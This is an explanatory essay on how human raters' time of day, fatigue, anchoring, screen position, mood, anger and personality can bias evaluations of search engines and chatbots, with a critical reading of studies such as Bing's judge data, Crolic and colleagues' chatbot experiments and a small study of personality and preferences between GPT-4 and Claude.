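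The Bing judges had more training than most people who rate chatbots. They had read tens of pages of guidelines and passed a test, and auditors regularly compared their scores with those of other judges and specialists. They earned an hourly wage, so they had little reason to rush. Thomas and colleagues expect larger effects among workers with less training and more incentive to hurry. That is plausible, but the effects at Bing may not be the same size in chatbot ratings.

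### The hour and the weekday

The time analysis used several hundred thousand labels from almost 20 combinations of language and region, with about 10,000 labels for each hour of the day. Scores were almost 2 points above the overall average at 2pm in the judge's local time and much lower between 2am and 6am. The effect ranged from −3.79 points at the worst hour to +2.71 at the best. This 6.5-point gap is roughly equivalent to moving one label in four by one step, and it is larger than the usual difference between two versions of a search engine, which is a few points at most.

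The day of the week mattered less, with effects from −1.02 to +1.22 points. Judges generally gave higher scores early in the week, but the pattern varied by region. Scores rose sharply at weekends in the United States and less sharply in China, while judges in Spain gave very low scores on Mondays. A single worldwide correction for Mondays would therefore make some regions' scores less accurate.

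### Separating the hour from the judge

Scores could be lower at night just because stricter judges do more of the labeling then. Suppose Ana's scores average 50 and Ben's average 70, whatever the hour. Ana labels 80 pages at night and 20 by day, and Ben does the reverse. The average score is 54 at night and 66 by day, a gap of 12 points.

Thomas and colleagues checked for this with a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates differences between judges separately from the effect of interest. In simplified form it is

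score = overall average + judge's level + effect of the hour + residual

The judge's level is a random effect, which means that the model treats the judges as a sample from a larger population and estimates how widely their levels vary. Because each judge has their own level, the estimated effect of the hour comes mostly from comparing the same person's scores at different times. For Ana and Ben, the estimated effect would be zero. If both instead scored 5 points lower at night than by day, the raw gap would be 17 points, but the estimated effect would be only about 5.

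Bing's hourly pattern remained after this adjustment for differences between judges, so it was not just a result of different people working at different times. The adjustment was necessary because ratings varied far more between judges than between hours. The middle half of the judges spanned about 15 points in the time-of-day model, and individual judges' levels ranged from 7 to 79 in the session-length model.

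The random effect does not rule out every other explanation. Nobody assigned judges to hours at random, and someone labelling pages at 4am may have slept badly or already worked a long day. The result therefore combines the effect of the hour with the effects of whatever led people to work then. The pages may have differed too, since Bing randomised them only among those available at the time, and Thomas and colleagues describe a random effect for the judge but none for the page. They used only results from production-quality systems, which makes a large difference in page quality between hours less likely.

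### Mood as a possible explanation

Thomas and colleagues suggest that daily changes in mood may explain the hourly pattern, but they did not measure the judges' mood. A crowd worker who labelled hate speech in another study, *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), did say that on some days irritation at how sensitive everyone is might lead them to choose "non-hate speech".

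People's wellbeing does change over the day, but the pattern does not match Bing's very well. *Will things feel better in the morning?* (Bu, Bone and Fancourt, 2025) analysed repeated surveys of 49,218 adults in England, also using mixed-effects models. People generally felt best early in the morning and worst around midnight, while Bing's scores were high from the morning into the early afternoon. The differences in wellbeing were also small, at most 15% of a standard deviation. The analysis left out the hours between midnight and 6am, when Bing's scores were lowest.

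*Timing matters! Academic assessment changes throughout the day* (Vicario, Nitsche and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger daily swing. Across 104,552 oral exams at an Italian university, the pass rate was 54% at 8am, 72% at noon and 51% at 4pm. But students may also perform better at noon, and the data cannot separate their performance from the examiners' judgement. Bing's data have less of this problem, because a web page is usually the same at noon as at 8am.

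Time of day does not always visibly affect ratings. In *SCOOTER* (2025), crowd workers rated real and altered images, and their average ratings were mostly consistent across five bands of starting times, with some larger deviations in one experiment. This is weak evidence against an effect like Bing's, because each band contained different people, whose differences could hide a small change within each person. Researchers would have to measure mood or change it in an experiment to find out whether it is responsible.

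### Long sessions and first labels

Judges at Bing gave higher scores the longer they worked, by an average of 1.09 points for each hour of a session. (A session ended when a judge took a break of more than an hour.) Over a session, judges also spent less time on each label, and their consecutive scores became more alike. Thomas and colleagues think that tired judges find it easier to assume that a page is adequate than to check it. They also mention that the interface may have made the buttons for good scores easier to click. Overnight, however, scores fell as judges kept working, so subtracting a fixed number of points per hour can't correct for fatigue.

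Other labelling projects show signs of fatigue, though not always the same ones. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators gave longer runs of identical labels in later batches, with the average run growing from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. For two of the annotators, long runs became more common in the batches where agreement fell most steeply.

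In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) studied more than a million answers from people labelling street images for a professional platform. As a person worked without a break, their disagreement with the majority first fell and then rose, which would fit warming up followed by fatigue. A second, smaller set of images showed no clear pattern once the analysis accounted for differences between workers and between images. These workers answered questions such as whether an object was a human being, so most of their disagreements were probably errors.

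A judge's first label in a session also predicted the labels that followed. If it was "perfect", later labels were 47% more likely than usual to be "perfect". If it was "bad", later labels were 9% more likely to be "bad" and 14% less likely to be "perfect". This pattern held for all five labels except "fair". Thomas and colleagues attribute it to anchoring, the tendency to judge later things by reference to an earlier one.

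At Bing, the second label in a session was the most likely to match the first, the third was less likely to, and the excess of matches disappeared some time after the tenth. This decline is good evidence that the first label influenced the next few, because leniency alone would make a match equally likely throughout the session. The percentages for whole sessions probably overstate that influence, because they also include differences in leniency, and a lenient judge would give "perfect" first and often thereafter without any anchoring.

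Earlier items can also push scores the other way. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several highly subjective texts, they tended to score the next one as less subjective than they otherwise might have. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) tested the effect of order by showing 240 workers the same five items in all 120 possible orders. The two worst items scored lower the later they appeared, and the best item scored somewhat higher. Workers apparently scored cautiously at first in case something better or worse came later. A fixed order would therefore make early responses look more alike than they are.

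Bing's judges also gave higher scores as they became familiar with a website. Each additional page a judge saw from the same site scored about half a point higher than the one before, so the fifth scored about 2 points higher than the first. Raters who see many answers from one chatbot might similarly warm to its style, but the Bing data cannot show whether they do.

### How a schedule can produce a false improvement

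In a hypothetical test, a team compares its existing search engine, the baseline, with a new version that is exactly as good. Judges score the baseline's pages at 3am and the new version's at noon. The effects in this example are invented but fall within the range that Bing measured.

| | Baseline at 3am | New version at noon |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 60 | 60 |
| Effect of the hour | −3 | +2 |
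| Average score | 57 | 62 |

The new version appears to be 5 points better. If it were actually 2 points worse, it would still appear 3 points better.

Collecting more labels makes this mistake more convincing. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 30 points. With 100 independent scores for each version, the standard error of the difference is about 4.2 points, and the team might reasonably attribute the 5-point gap to chance. With 10,000 scores each, the standard error is about 0.4 points, and the same false gap is highly statistically significant.

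Thomas and colleagues point out that this can happen by accident. A team often scores its baseline first and later collects labels only for unjudged pages that the new version returns. If 80% of the new version's pages already have night-time labels and judges score the other 20% at noon, the new version's average is 0.8 × 57 + 0.2 × 62 = 58. The false improvement is then only 1 point, which is easier to mistake for real progress.

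Releasing both sets of pages to judges at the same time or mixing them in random order avoids the problem. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) gives an example from a study of a rhetorical pattern in research papers. One annotator labelled two batches on different days, and the share of examples from 2026 papers that the annotator found annoying rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second. Because the items came in random order, the shift affected all groups of papers alike, so it distorted the overall rate of annoyance more than the comparisons between groups.

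### Left and right

If a judge tends to give lower scores at 3am, a side-by-side comparison cancels that out, but the judge may still favour one side of the screen. Bing showed 1,000 untrained judges two copies of the same page of search results, one on a white background and the other on a bright green background that made the text hard to read. Half the judges saw the green page on the left, and 32% of them preferred it, compared with 21% of those who saw it on the right.

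Experienced judges showed a much smaller bias. In more than 50,000 judgements of about 5,000 pairs of results pages, appearing on the left increased preference for a page by about 2%. Thomas and colleagues attribute the difference to the judges' experience, though the two tests also used different pages. A 2% effect hardly matters when one page is far better, but it can decide a comparison between two almost equally good versions.

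Comparisons of language models give mixed evidence of position bias. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. People may favour what they read last, but stronger models may also have supplied more of the second responses, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. *PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of models in several languages, tested position directly by repeating 10% of its comparisons with the options swapped. Human choices were more than 90% consistent on average. A bias as large as the one among Bing's untrained judges would have changed at least 11% of choices, so any bias here was probably smaller, but a bias of 2% could still go unnoticed among the choices that did change.

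## Angry customers and humanlike chatbots: how mood enters a rating

Bing's judges may have given lower scores at night because they were in a worse mood, but nobody asked them how they felt. In *Blame the Bot*, marketing researchers Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of anger more directly. They report that angry customers were less satisfied with a customer-service chatbot when it seemed more human, while other customers were not. They used logs from a real chatbot and experiments that varied both the customer's mood and the bot's appearance.

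### The phone company's logs

The logs cover 461,689 chats between an international mobile phone company's bot and its customers in one European country, from September 2016 to August 2017. The bot had a name, a cartoon portrait of a young woman and a profile page listing likes and dislikes. Customers could give it one to five stars at the end of a chat. Only 7.5% did so, and the average rating was 2.16 stars.

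Every customer saw the same humanlike bot, so Crolic and colleagues counted how often each customer typed the bot's name as a sign of how human it seemed to them. They measured anger with software that calculates the share of angry words in a text. They then used a regression to relate both measures to the star rating, adjusting for how well the bot had understood the customer and for who chose to leave a rating.

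Angry customers who used the name gave lower ratings, but using it made no significant difference when customers typed no angry words. The interaction between anger and use of the name was only just significant (p = 0.05). The drop was nearly the same at higher and lower levels of anger (0.35 and 0.33 on the regression's scale), so the presence of anger seems to have mattered more than its degree.

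This is weak evidence that anger caused the lower ratings. A customer may grow angry because the bot is failing, and may then type its name to scold it. Crolic and colleagues refitted the regression to allow for anger that arose during the chat and got a similar result, though they accept that the chat caused some of the anger. In a plain-language summary, *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions*, they blame the bot's humanlike appearance, but its appearance never varied, so this claim can't be tested with the logs.

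### The broken camera

The first experiment did vary the bot. Crolic and colleagues asked 201 online workers to imagine that a camera they had bought for a trip had arrived broken. In the version meant to make people angry, the camera had also come late, and the company's staff had kept the customer on hold and passed them from person to person.

The workers then chatted with a scripted bot. For half, it was named "the Automated Customer Service Center". For the rest, it was "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", which had a portrait and called itself "I". Both chats ended with a promise that someone would get in touch, so the bot neither solved the problem nor clearly failed. The workers gave it up to five stars on five qualities, including helpfulness, and the table shows the averages. The last row comes from an otherwise identical experiment that used a sad story.

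| Participants | Plain bot | Humanlike bot | Humanlike minus plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.16 | 3.44 | +0.28 |
| Angry | 2.58 | 2.09 | −0.49 |
| Sad (separate experiment) | 1.90 | 2.53 | +0.63 |

Angry participants rated the humanlike bot about half a star lower than the non-humanlike one (p = 0.04), which is roughly 0.4 standard deviations if the groups were equal in size. Neutral participants slightly preferred the humanlike bot, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Anger itself had a much larger effect, accounting for about 15% of the relevant variance, while the interaction between anger and type of bot accounted for about 3%.

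Sad participants clearly preferred the humanlike bot, so a rater's bad mood alone is not enough to predict which bot they will like. Crolic and colleagues argue that anger, unlike sadness, makes people want to blame and punish someone.

It is less clear how angry a customer has to be for a humanlike bot to be penalized. Before the experiment, other people read the two camera stories and rated how angry each would make them on a scale from 1 to 7. The angry story averaged 6.06 and the neutral one 5.46, so the "neutral" participants were probably annoyed too. The later experiments used a different pair of stories, and the angry one averaged 5.46. Those experiments found a penalty for the humanlike bot at the same level of expected anger that had produced none in the camera experiment. Different people rated each pair of stories, though, so the figures may not be strictly comparable.

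### Raised expectations

Crolic and colleagues propose that people expect a bot with a name and a face to be more capable. In this account, everyone is disappointed when it performs no better than a plain bot, but angry people are more willing to punish it. Three further experiments tested parts of this explanation, using ratings of the company or willingness to buy from it instead of ratings of the bot.

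In one of them, 419 participants read the angry story and then got either a clear answer or a vague one. After a vague answer, they rated the company 5.06 out of 7 if they had met the plain bot, 4.69 if they had met Jamie without a portrait and 4.28 if they had met Jamie with one. After a clear answer, the type of bot made no significant difference. That fits the explanation, since customers have less reason to be disappointed when the bot solves their problem, but the interaction between bot type and answer clarity was not significant (p = 0.07).

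In the next study, 192 participants rated the bot's efficacy before and after the chat. They expected Jamie to be more effective than the plain bot (5.50 against 4.94 out of 7), but afterwards they rated the two about equally (3.88 and 4.09). Angry participants were less willing to buy from the company after chatting with Jamie than after chatting with the plain bot (2.73 against 3.57), while for neutral participants the bot made no significant difference. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, found an indirect effect through expectations among angry participants, but it was not significantly stronger than among neutral ones.

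The last experiment tested the mechanism by trying to lower some participants' expectations. All 302 participants read the angry story, and half also read a warning that the bot was just a bot and that they should not get their hopes too high. Participants who weren't warned rated the company 3.90 after meeting Jamie and 4.63 after meeting the plain bot. Among those who were warned, the ratings were 4.32 and 4.25, so the penalty disappeared.

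This is the best evidence for the mechanism, but the gap closed partly because Jamie's company gained 0.42 points and partly because the plain bot's company lost 0.38. Preventing disappointment explains only the gain. Perhaps a company looks worse when it tells angry customers not to hope for much. Everyone in this experiment was angry, so it cannot show whether calm customers would have reacted differently.

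The main interactions in the five studies had p-values between 0.02 and 0.07. A real effect of reasonable size, tested with large enough samples, would normally produce some much smaller p-values, so the finding needs to be replicated with larger samples.

The wording of the question may also matter. Even in the last experiment, where everyone was angry, participants' judgements of what the bot had done for them did not differ significantly between the two bots. Anger may therefore affect a rater's answer less when the question is narrowly about the help received than when it is about overall satisfaction.

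### From scripted bots to language models

These bots predate large language models, and participants in the experiments mostly picked their answers from drop-down menus. Crolic and colleagues expected the difference between angry and calm customers to shrink once chatbots could perform as well as their humanlike appearance suggests, though they did not think this would happen soon. Today's models can resolve many requests that a scripted bot could not, and in the experiments a humanlike bot did not lower ratings when it resolved the request. The half-star figure is therefore a poor guide to current systems.

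The general pattern is more likely to carry over, because language models also differ in how warm and personal they sound. They still fail at some tasks, and an angry user may resent a failure more if it follows a friendly and confident opening. This is a guess from the older results and would need testing.

### Why a comparison does not cancel the anger

Comparing two ratings cancels only the part of a mood that affects both equally. In the camera experiment, anger lowered the plain bot's rating by 0.58 stars and the humanlike bot's by 1.35. If the same people had rated both bots, the comparison would have cancelled only the shared 0.58 stars. The remaining 0.77 is enough to turn the humanlike bot's 0.28-star lead into a 0.49-star deficit.

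Suppose the difference between a person's two ratings has a standard deviation of one star. The humanlike bot would then win 61% of comparisons among neutral raters and 31% among angry ones. Crolic and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 20% of calls to call centres involve hostile or angry customers. If 20% of raters were angry, the humanlike bot would win 55% of comparisons overall, and if half were angry, it would win 46%. Two teams could therefore test the same two bots and reach opposite conclusions because one recruited its raters from a complaints queue. Counterbalancing the bots' positions on the screen would not help, because anger changes how raters judge the humanlike style wherever it appears.

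This calculation probably overstates the effect in ordinary evaluations. Each participant used only one bot, whereas a hired rater usually reads about someone else's problem and sees both finished answers at once, so expectations have little time to build up. Blind evaluations also hide names and portraits, though they can't hide tone.

The result is also hard to apply to raters because the company in the story had caused the anger, so a low rating for its service may have been partly fair. The experiments do not show whether anger from elsewhere, such as an argument at home, would have the same effect.

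### Mood as information

The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed a general explanation of how mood could affect a judgement. When people evaluate something, they often ask themselves how they feel about it, and they may mistake an unrelated mood for a reaction to it. A rater who slept badly might read a good answer, feel flat, and conclude that the answer is dull.

A rival theory held that a bad mood affects judgement by bringing bad memories to mind. If people are instead using the mood as information, they should discount it once they notice that it has an irrelevant cause, but noticing the cause should make little difference if bad memories are responsible.

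Schwarz and Clore tested this in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983). They asked 61 undergraduates to describe a happy or sad event in detail and then rate their satisfaction with life. Schwarz and Clore later recalled in *Mood as Information* (2003) that the students sat in a small, dark, soundproof room. The experimenters told some of them that the room tended to make people tense and depressed. Those who described a sad event reported lower satisfaction with life, but the effect was much smaller when they could blame the room for their mood.

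In the second experiment, an interviewer telephoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days. They were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days, unless the interviewer had first drawn their attention to the weather.

According to Schwarz and Clore, anger should affect unrelated judgements less easily than a vague bad mood does, because angry people usually know what they are angry about. Anger may affect such judgements most after it has faded into an irritation with no obvious source. If so, asking raters whether they are angry would miss some of the people whose ratings are affected.

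A good mood does not always raise a rating, either. Schwarz and Clore discuss experiments by the psychologist Leonard Martin and his colleagues, in which people judged how well a sad story succeeded in making them sad. Happy people are likely to conclude that it failed. A cheerful rater might similarly find a chatbot's condolences less moving than a gloomy rater would.

### What the replications found

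Early studies of mood and life satisfaction had an average of 11 people in each group and found very large effects, typically 1 to 2.5 standard deviations, according to *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018). Later studies have not reproduced effects of that size.

Such effects are hard to believe because the experiment has to change the judgement by first changing the mood. *The Manipulation of Affect* (2020), a meta-analysis of 874 samples, found that procedures meant to induce a feeling changed it by 1.32 standard deviations on average. For a change of that size to move life satisfaction by 2 standard deviations, each standard deviation of mood would have to move it by about 1.5, and mood would then matter more than everything else in a person's life.

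Yap and colleagues, including Lucas, ran nine replications with samples five to ten times as large as the originals. Most of the effects were not significant, and the pooled estimate was about 0.15 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the average original effect.

The weather result has held up less well. *Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) points out that the original gap between sunny and rainy days was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, larger than the gap of about 1.5 between people who had married in the past year and people who had lost a spouse. An Australian survey with 90,000 observations found practically no effect of weather. Lucas and Lawless found the same in a sample of almost a million Americans, even on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season. *The impact of daily weather conditions on life satisfaction* (Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad), however, found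 a statistically significant effect in two large Canadian health surveys, though in surveys of that size even a tiny effect can be significant.

Schwarz objected, in an email to Simonsohn, that the 1983 study was about people misreading their moods, not about the weather, and that the later surveys had not even measured mood. The original sunny days were also unusual, since they were the first of spring after a long grey spell. Simonsohn replied that the rainy days produced the difference, and that they came several days into a wet period and so were much like the days before them. But he agreed that the failure of the weather effect does not refute the wider theory. Schwarz and Clore declined to comment in his article.

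This defence works against the weather surveys but not against the nine replications, which examined mood itself. *Reinterpreting mood induction experiments* (Diener, Cha and Oishi, 2023) gives a better reason for caution. It found that most experiments change moods only slightly in absolute terms, and that people often stay in a mildly good mood even after a procedure meant to make them feel bad. The replications may therefore provide little evidence about raters who are truly furious or miserable.

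Studies of everyday moods do not settle whether mood affects ratings. Lucas cites work by Eid and Diener, who questioned people repeatedly over three months and found that their moods fluctuated considerably but their life satisfaction did not. In *Affect and satisfaction time dependency*, by contrast, satisfaction ratings rose and fell with people's feelings at the time, but a good event could have improved both the feelings and the ratings.

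It is uncertain how well any of this applies to ratings of helpfulness. When people judge their lives, they can draw on things that are always on their minds, such as their health and relationships, so mood may have little effect. Mood could matter more when a rater compares two unfamiliar answers and has no settled opinion to draw on. But the rater can also check the answers on the screen instead of relying on a feeling.

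If the replicated effect did apply, it would be small but not always negligible. Suppose a rater's mood lowered the rating of one of two equally good responses by 0.15 standard deviations and didn't affect the other. With independent errors, the unaffected response would win about 54% of comparisons. That could determine which of two closely matched models ranks higher.

One effect of context on life satisfaction did hold up in a very large sample from the polling company Gallup. People reported lower satisfaction when the interviewer had just asked them about politics. The difference disappeared when the interviewer followed the politics questions with one that turned people's attention back to their own lives before asking about satisfaction. A similar question before a rating task might help raters set aside whatever they were just doing, although the Gallup result does not show that it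 would remove a mood.

### Raters of current systems

The closest study of a language model is a small one, *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (2025). Brun, Liu and colleagues gave 30 friends and relatives an imaginary computer problem and an emotional state to adopt, such as having had a rough day at work. Participants filled in a mood questionnaire before and after chatting with one of two versions of ChatGPT-3.5. One version responded to the user's emotions and the other stayed stoic.

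Negative feelings fell from 2.49 to 1.90 on a five-point scale, and about two thirds of participants said the bot had solved their problem. Neither result differed significantly between the versions. But participants who used the emotionally sensitive version trusted it more (4.14 versus 3.13 out of 5) and thought it more capable (4.29 versus 3.50).

Brun and colleagues do not report whether people's moods before the chat predicted their ratings afterwards. With six emotional states and two bots, the study had only two or three people per combination, too few to repeat Crolic and colleagues' test. The bots may not have caused the drop in negative feelings, since there was no comparison group without a chat and feelings from imagining a bad day may fade on their own. But if chatting with a model changes how people feel, a mood questionnaire given afterwards would partly measure the model's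 effect.

A rater's frame of mind can affect a rating even when the responses are no different. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) examined choice rather than mood, and found that people's ratings of an AI's empathy depended on whether they had chosen to talk to an AI. A model judge coded the empathy in the AI's replies, and the results suggested that the choice had changed how people experienced the conversation, not what the AI wrote.

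Annotators sometimes mention their mood or surroundings. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* reports interviews with nine crowd workers about labelling sexist tweets, one of whom said that irritation might lead to a "non-hate speech" label. An occasion effect that favours one label in this way may not cancel out in a comparison. For the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, annotators worked online wherever they liked, over about a week per batch, and the possible influence of their location came up in interviews. Such remarks help in deciding what to measure, but people cannot observe how they would have judged in a different mood.

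No published study appears to have induced a mood in raters and then measured their pairwise preferences between language models. Such an experiment would randomly assign raters to moods and show them all the same pairs of responses, with one warm and one plain reply in each pair. The researchers would need to check whether angry raters chose different responses, because lower scores alone would not show a problem. They would also need a separate group of sad raters, since anger and sadness pushed preferences in opposite directions in Crolic and colleagues' experiments.

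## Thirty-two students and two models: personality and perceived helpfulness

Unlike a passing mood, a lasting trait would affect a rater's choices in every session. *Personality Matters* (Yunusov, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that personality strongly affects which language model people find helpful. In the study, participants labelled Rationals preferred GPT-4, those labelled Idealists preferred Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the two models came out almost level overall. Both models are long out of date, but the claim matters for any comparison because, if it is right, two models can tie overall even when groups of users disagree about which is more helpful.

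The group names come from the Keirsey Temperament Sorter, a questionnaire that condenses the Myers-Briggs personality types into four. Rationals are supposed to be analytical and strategic, Idealists imaginative and driven by values, Guardians responsible and attentive to detail, and Artisans adaptable and quick to act. Yunusov and colleagues recruited 32 university students, eight of each type. Four of each type used GPT-4 and four used Claude, and none of the students knew which model they were using. The paper does not describe how the researchers assigned the models.

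Each student did four tasks in random order: answering two questions about a dataset of 500 student loans, writing poems, improving an email to a professor, and identifying a lost city from a few clues. After each task, the student rated the model's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows the published ratings averaged over the four tasks.

| Type | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 | GPT-4 minus Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
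| Rationals | 4.31 | 3.56 | +0.75 |
| Idealists | 3.63 | 4.38 | −0.75 |
| Guardians | 3.81 | 3.63 | +0.19 |
| Artisans | 3.69 | 3.56 | +0.13 |
| All students | 3.86 | 3.78 | +0.08 |

The paper's text gives slightly different figures, with overall averages of 3.87 and 3.85 and a Rational average of 3.7 for Claude. It also reports Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations, as 1.31 for the Rationals and 1.44 for the Idealists. Researchers conventionally call a *d* of 0.8 or more large.

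### Four people in each group

No student used both models. The Rationals' "preference" for GPT-4 is a difference between four students who used GPT-4 and four others who used Claude, so differences in how strictly those eight students score do not cancel out. If one of the four Claude users gave every task a 2 where a typical student would give a 4, that student alone would lower the group's average by half a point, two thirds of the reported gap.

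A confidence interval shows how much uncertainty such small groups leave. The usual approximation for the standard error of *d*, with *n*₁ and *n*₂ people in the two groups, is

standard error = √[(*n*₁ + *n*₂) / (*n*₁*n*₂) + *d*² / (2(*n*₁ + *n*₂))]

With four people in each group and a *d* of 1.31, the standard error is √(0.5 + 0.107), or 0.78. The 95% interval is 1.31 ± 1.96 × 0.78, or about −0.2 to 2.8. The Rationals' result is compatible with a very large preference for GPT-4, no preference, or even a slight preference for Claude. The Idealists' interval runs from about −0.1 to 3.0. Small samples also tend to exaggerate *d*, and the standard correction would reduce 1.31 to 1.14.

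Four ratings from one student share that student's strictness, so they provide less information than ratings from four students. Statisticians call this loss the design effect. Treating each group's 16 ratings as independent observations ignores it, which lowers the standard error to 0.39 and gives an interval of roughly 0.5 to 2.1, which excludes zero.

### What the effect sizes measure

Both intervals are correct only if *d* is the gap divided by the spread between people, and the published values were almost certainly not calculated that way. The Rationals' averages for the four tasks were 3.75, 4.5, 4 and 5 with GPT-4, and 2.75, 4, 4 and 3.5 with Claude. If these eight averages are the data points, their pooled standard deviation is 0.573, and the gap of 0.75 divided by 0.573 is 1.31. The same calculation for the Idealists gives 0.75 / 0.520, or 1.44. Both results match the reported figures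 exactly.

So Yunusov and colleagues appear to have compared the gap with how much ratings vary between tasks such as analysing loans and writing poems. Choosing four tasks of more equal difficulty would have increased *d* without changing anyone's preference. The gap in points is the same for both types, and the Idealists' *d* is larger only because their ratings of Claude hardly varied between tasks.

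A *d* based on people would depend on how consistent each student's ratings were across tasks, which the paper does not report. The published standard deviations suggest a value between about 0.7 and 1.2 for the Rationals and between 0.9 and 1.7 for the Idealists. The lower values assume that students who gave high ratings on one task did so on all of them, and the higher values assume that a student's four ratings were unrelated. These figures are rough, partly because one of the standard deviations must be wrong. The paper gives 2.30 for four ratings that average 2.75, but the maximum possible on a five-point scale is 2.06.

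A fairer test of the claim compares the two gaps directly, +0.75 and −0.75. On the same assumptions, the p-value for that 1.5-point difference would be between 0.02 and 0.16. A p-value of 0.02 would be respectable for a small study that had predicted that Rationals and Idealists would disagree. However, the paper reports no such prediction, and the four types form six pairs, any of which could have shown a difference by chance.

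Yunusov and colleagues also interpret results for single tasks, which gives 16 comparisons of four students with four others. If personality made no difference, 16 independent tests would still have a 56% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. They call the preferences significant but report no tests. They note that Guardians rated GPT-4 higher for data analysis (3.5 against 1.75) and Claude higher for information retrieval (4.25 against 3.25). This could be a real difference between tasks, or two or three students may have had trouble with a spreadsheet.

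The students' written comments come from the same 32 people as the ratings, so they are not independent support. The comments also don't fully match the ratings, since Guardians wrote more positively about Claude but gave GPT-4 a slightly higher average rating.

### Types and traits

Most personality researchers use the Big Five instead of types, scoring each person on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Yunusov and colleagues accept that the Keirsey types may be less precise and that personality is a matter of degree. They chose the types to get four equal groups, and they argue that a study using continuous traits would need an impractically large sample.

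That argument is mistaken for a study of one or two traits. Sorting people into types groups someone just over a boundary with someone far beyond it, and separates two people whose answers were nearly identical. This discards information about how much people differ, which makes a real effect harder to detect. A regression on each student's openness score, for example, could have used all 32 students at once without dividing them into groups of four.

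### How a tie can hide two groups

The evidence for these particular groups is thin, but opposite tastes can cancel out in an average, and the mix of raters then decides which model wins. If the gaps in the table are accurate and a team recruits from an engineering department where 70% of raters are Rationals and each other type makes up 10%, GPT-4 would win by 0.48 points. If 70% were Idealists instead, Claude would win by 0.42. Recruiting ten times as many people from the same department would make the team more confident in the result, but the result would still reflect that department's mix of types.

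*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) provides better evidence of opposite tastes, because every rater judged the same pairs of short stories. Seven students of English and psychology each compared 60 pairs, with one story by a reasoning model and one by a model without that training. Overall they chose the reasoning model's story 55.2% of the time, but individual students ranged from 36.7% to 80%. If all seven had shared the same taste, nearly all of them would have fallen between about 43% and 68%, allowing for chance. The students' tastes therefore differed, but the study did not measure their personalities, so it does not show which kind of person had which taste.

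In a much larger sample, the top-ranked model differed by age group. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK through Prolific, the company they work for. Each person held the same conversation with two anonymous models side by side and then chose between them. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first of 28 models among Americans aged 18 to 34, but fifth among Americans over 55 and tenth among Britons over 55. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in both older groups. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity.

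A team that recruited only young Americans could therefore have picked a different winner. Taste may not be the reason, because participants chose their own topics. Older people may have asked about different things, and Magistral may have been worse at those. Some of the changes in rank may also reflect only small differences between models, since many of them were too close to separate.

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) finds that Arena voters who write in different languages differ strongly in their preferences, and warns that a pooled ranking can erase conflicting preferences or follow the larger group. In early May 2026, only 50 rating points separated the top 50 models, so the first had about a 57% chance of beating the fiftieth. A modest change in who votes could therefore reorder the list.

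Apparent differences between groups of raters can be sampling noise. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which compares models on marketing ideas, the age groups between 25 and 64 largely agreed. The youngest and oldest groups seemed to differ more, but each supplied fewer than 200 evaluations, and the paper warns that these differences may be noise. The smallest groups in any study tend to look the most distinctive, and those in *Personality Matters* supplied 16 ratings each.

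### Personality in other studies of real people

Studies that measure the Big Five in real users give weaker and less consistent results. *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (Abukar, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a confirmation. Its 26 participants each used three versions of the same model, prompted to be extraverted, conscientious or neutral, on three different tasks. A generally generous rater therefore raised the scores of every version.

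Participants who were more extraverted than conscientious tended to trust the extraverted assistant more than the conscientious one, and the other participants tended to do the opposite (p = 0.019). The overall ratings followed the same pattern, but it was weaker and could be due to chance (p = 0.098). Most participants were young men who worked in or studied computing, and Abukar and colleagues treat the study as exploratory.

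A preregistered experiment with a far larger sample did not find that people prefer a personality like their own. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people in the UK discuss a controversial proposal, such as higher taxes on the rich, with GPT-5. The researchers randomly assigned the model to be extraverted or introverted and to argue for or against the proposal. People of all temperaments rated the extraverted model about equally. Introverts were less satisfied than extraverts with the introverted model, the opposite of what a preference for similarity would produce.

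Shared opinions mattered more than similar personalities. When the match between a person's opinions and the model's increased by one standard deviation, ratings of the model's competence rose by 0.19 standard deviations. The same increase in personality match was associated with a drop of 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. For prompts that involve politics or values, a team would probably learn more from asking raters for their views than from giving them a personality test.

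Some traits seem to affect how highly people rate everything. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, randomly paired 1,258 people with AI agents prompted to have different personalities, and each pair spent 40 minutes making display advertisements. Conscientious and agreeable people reported better teamwork in general, which could reflect better cooperation or more generous scoring. Generous scoring would cancel out when one person compares two models, but in the study of 32 students, an unusually agreeable group of four could make its model look more helpful.

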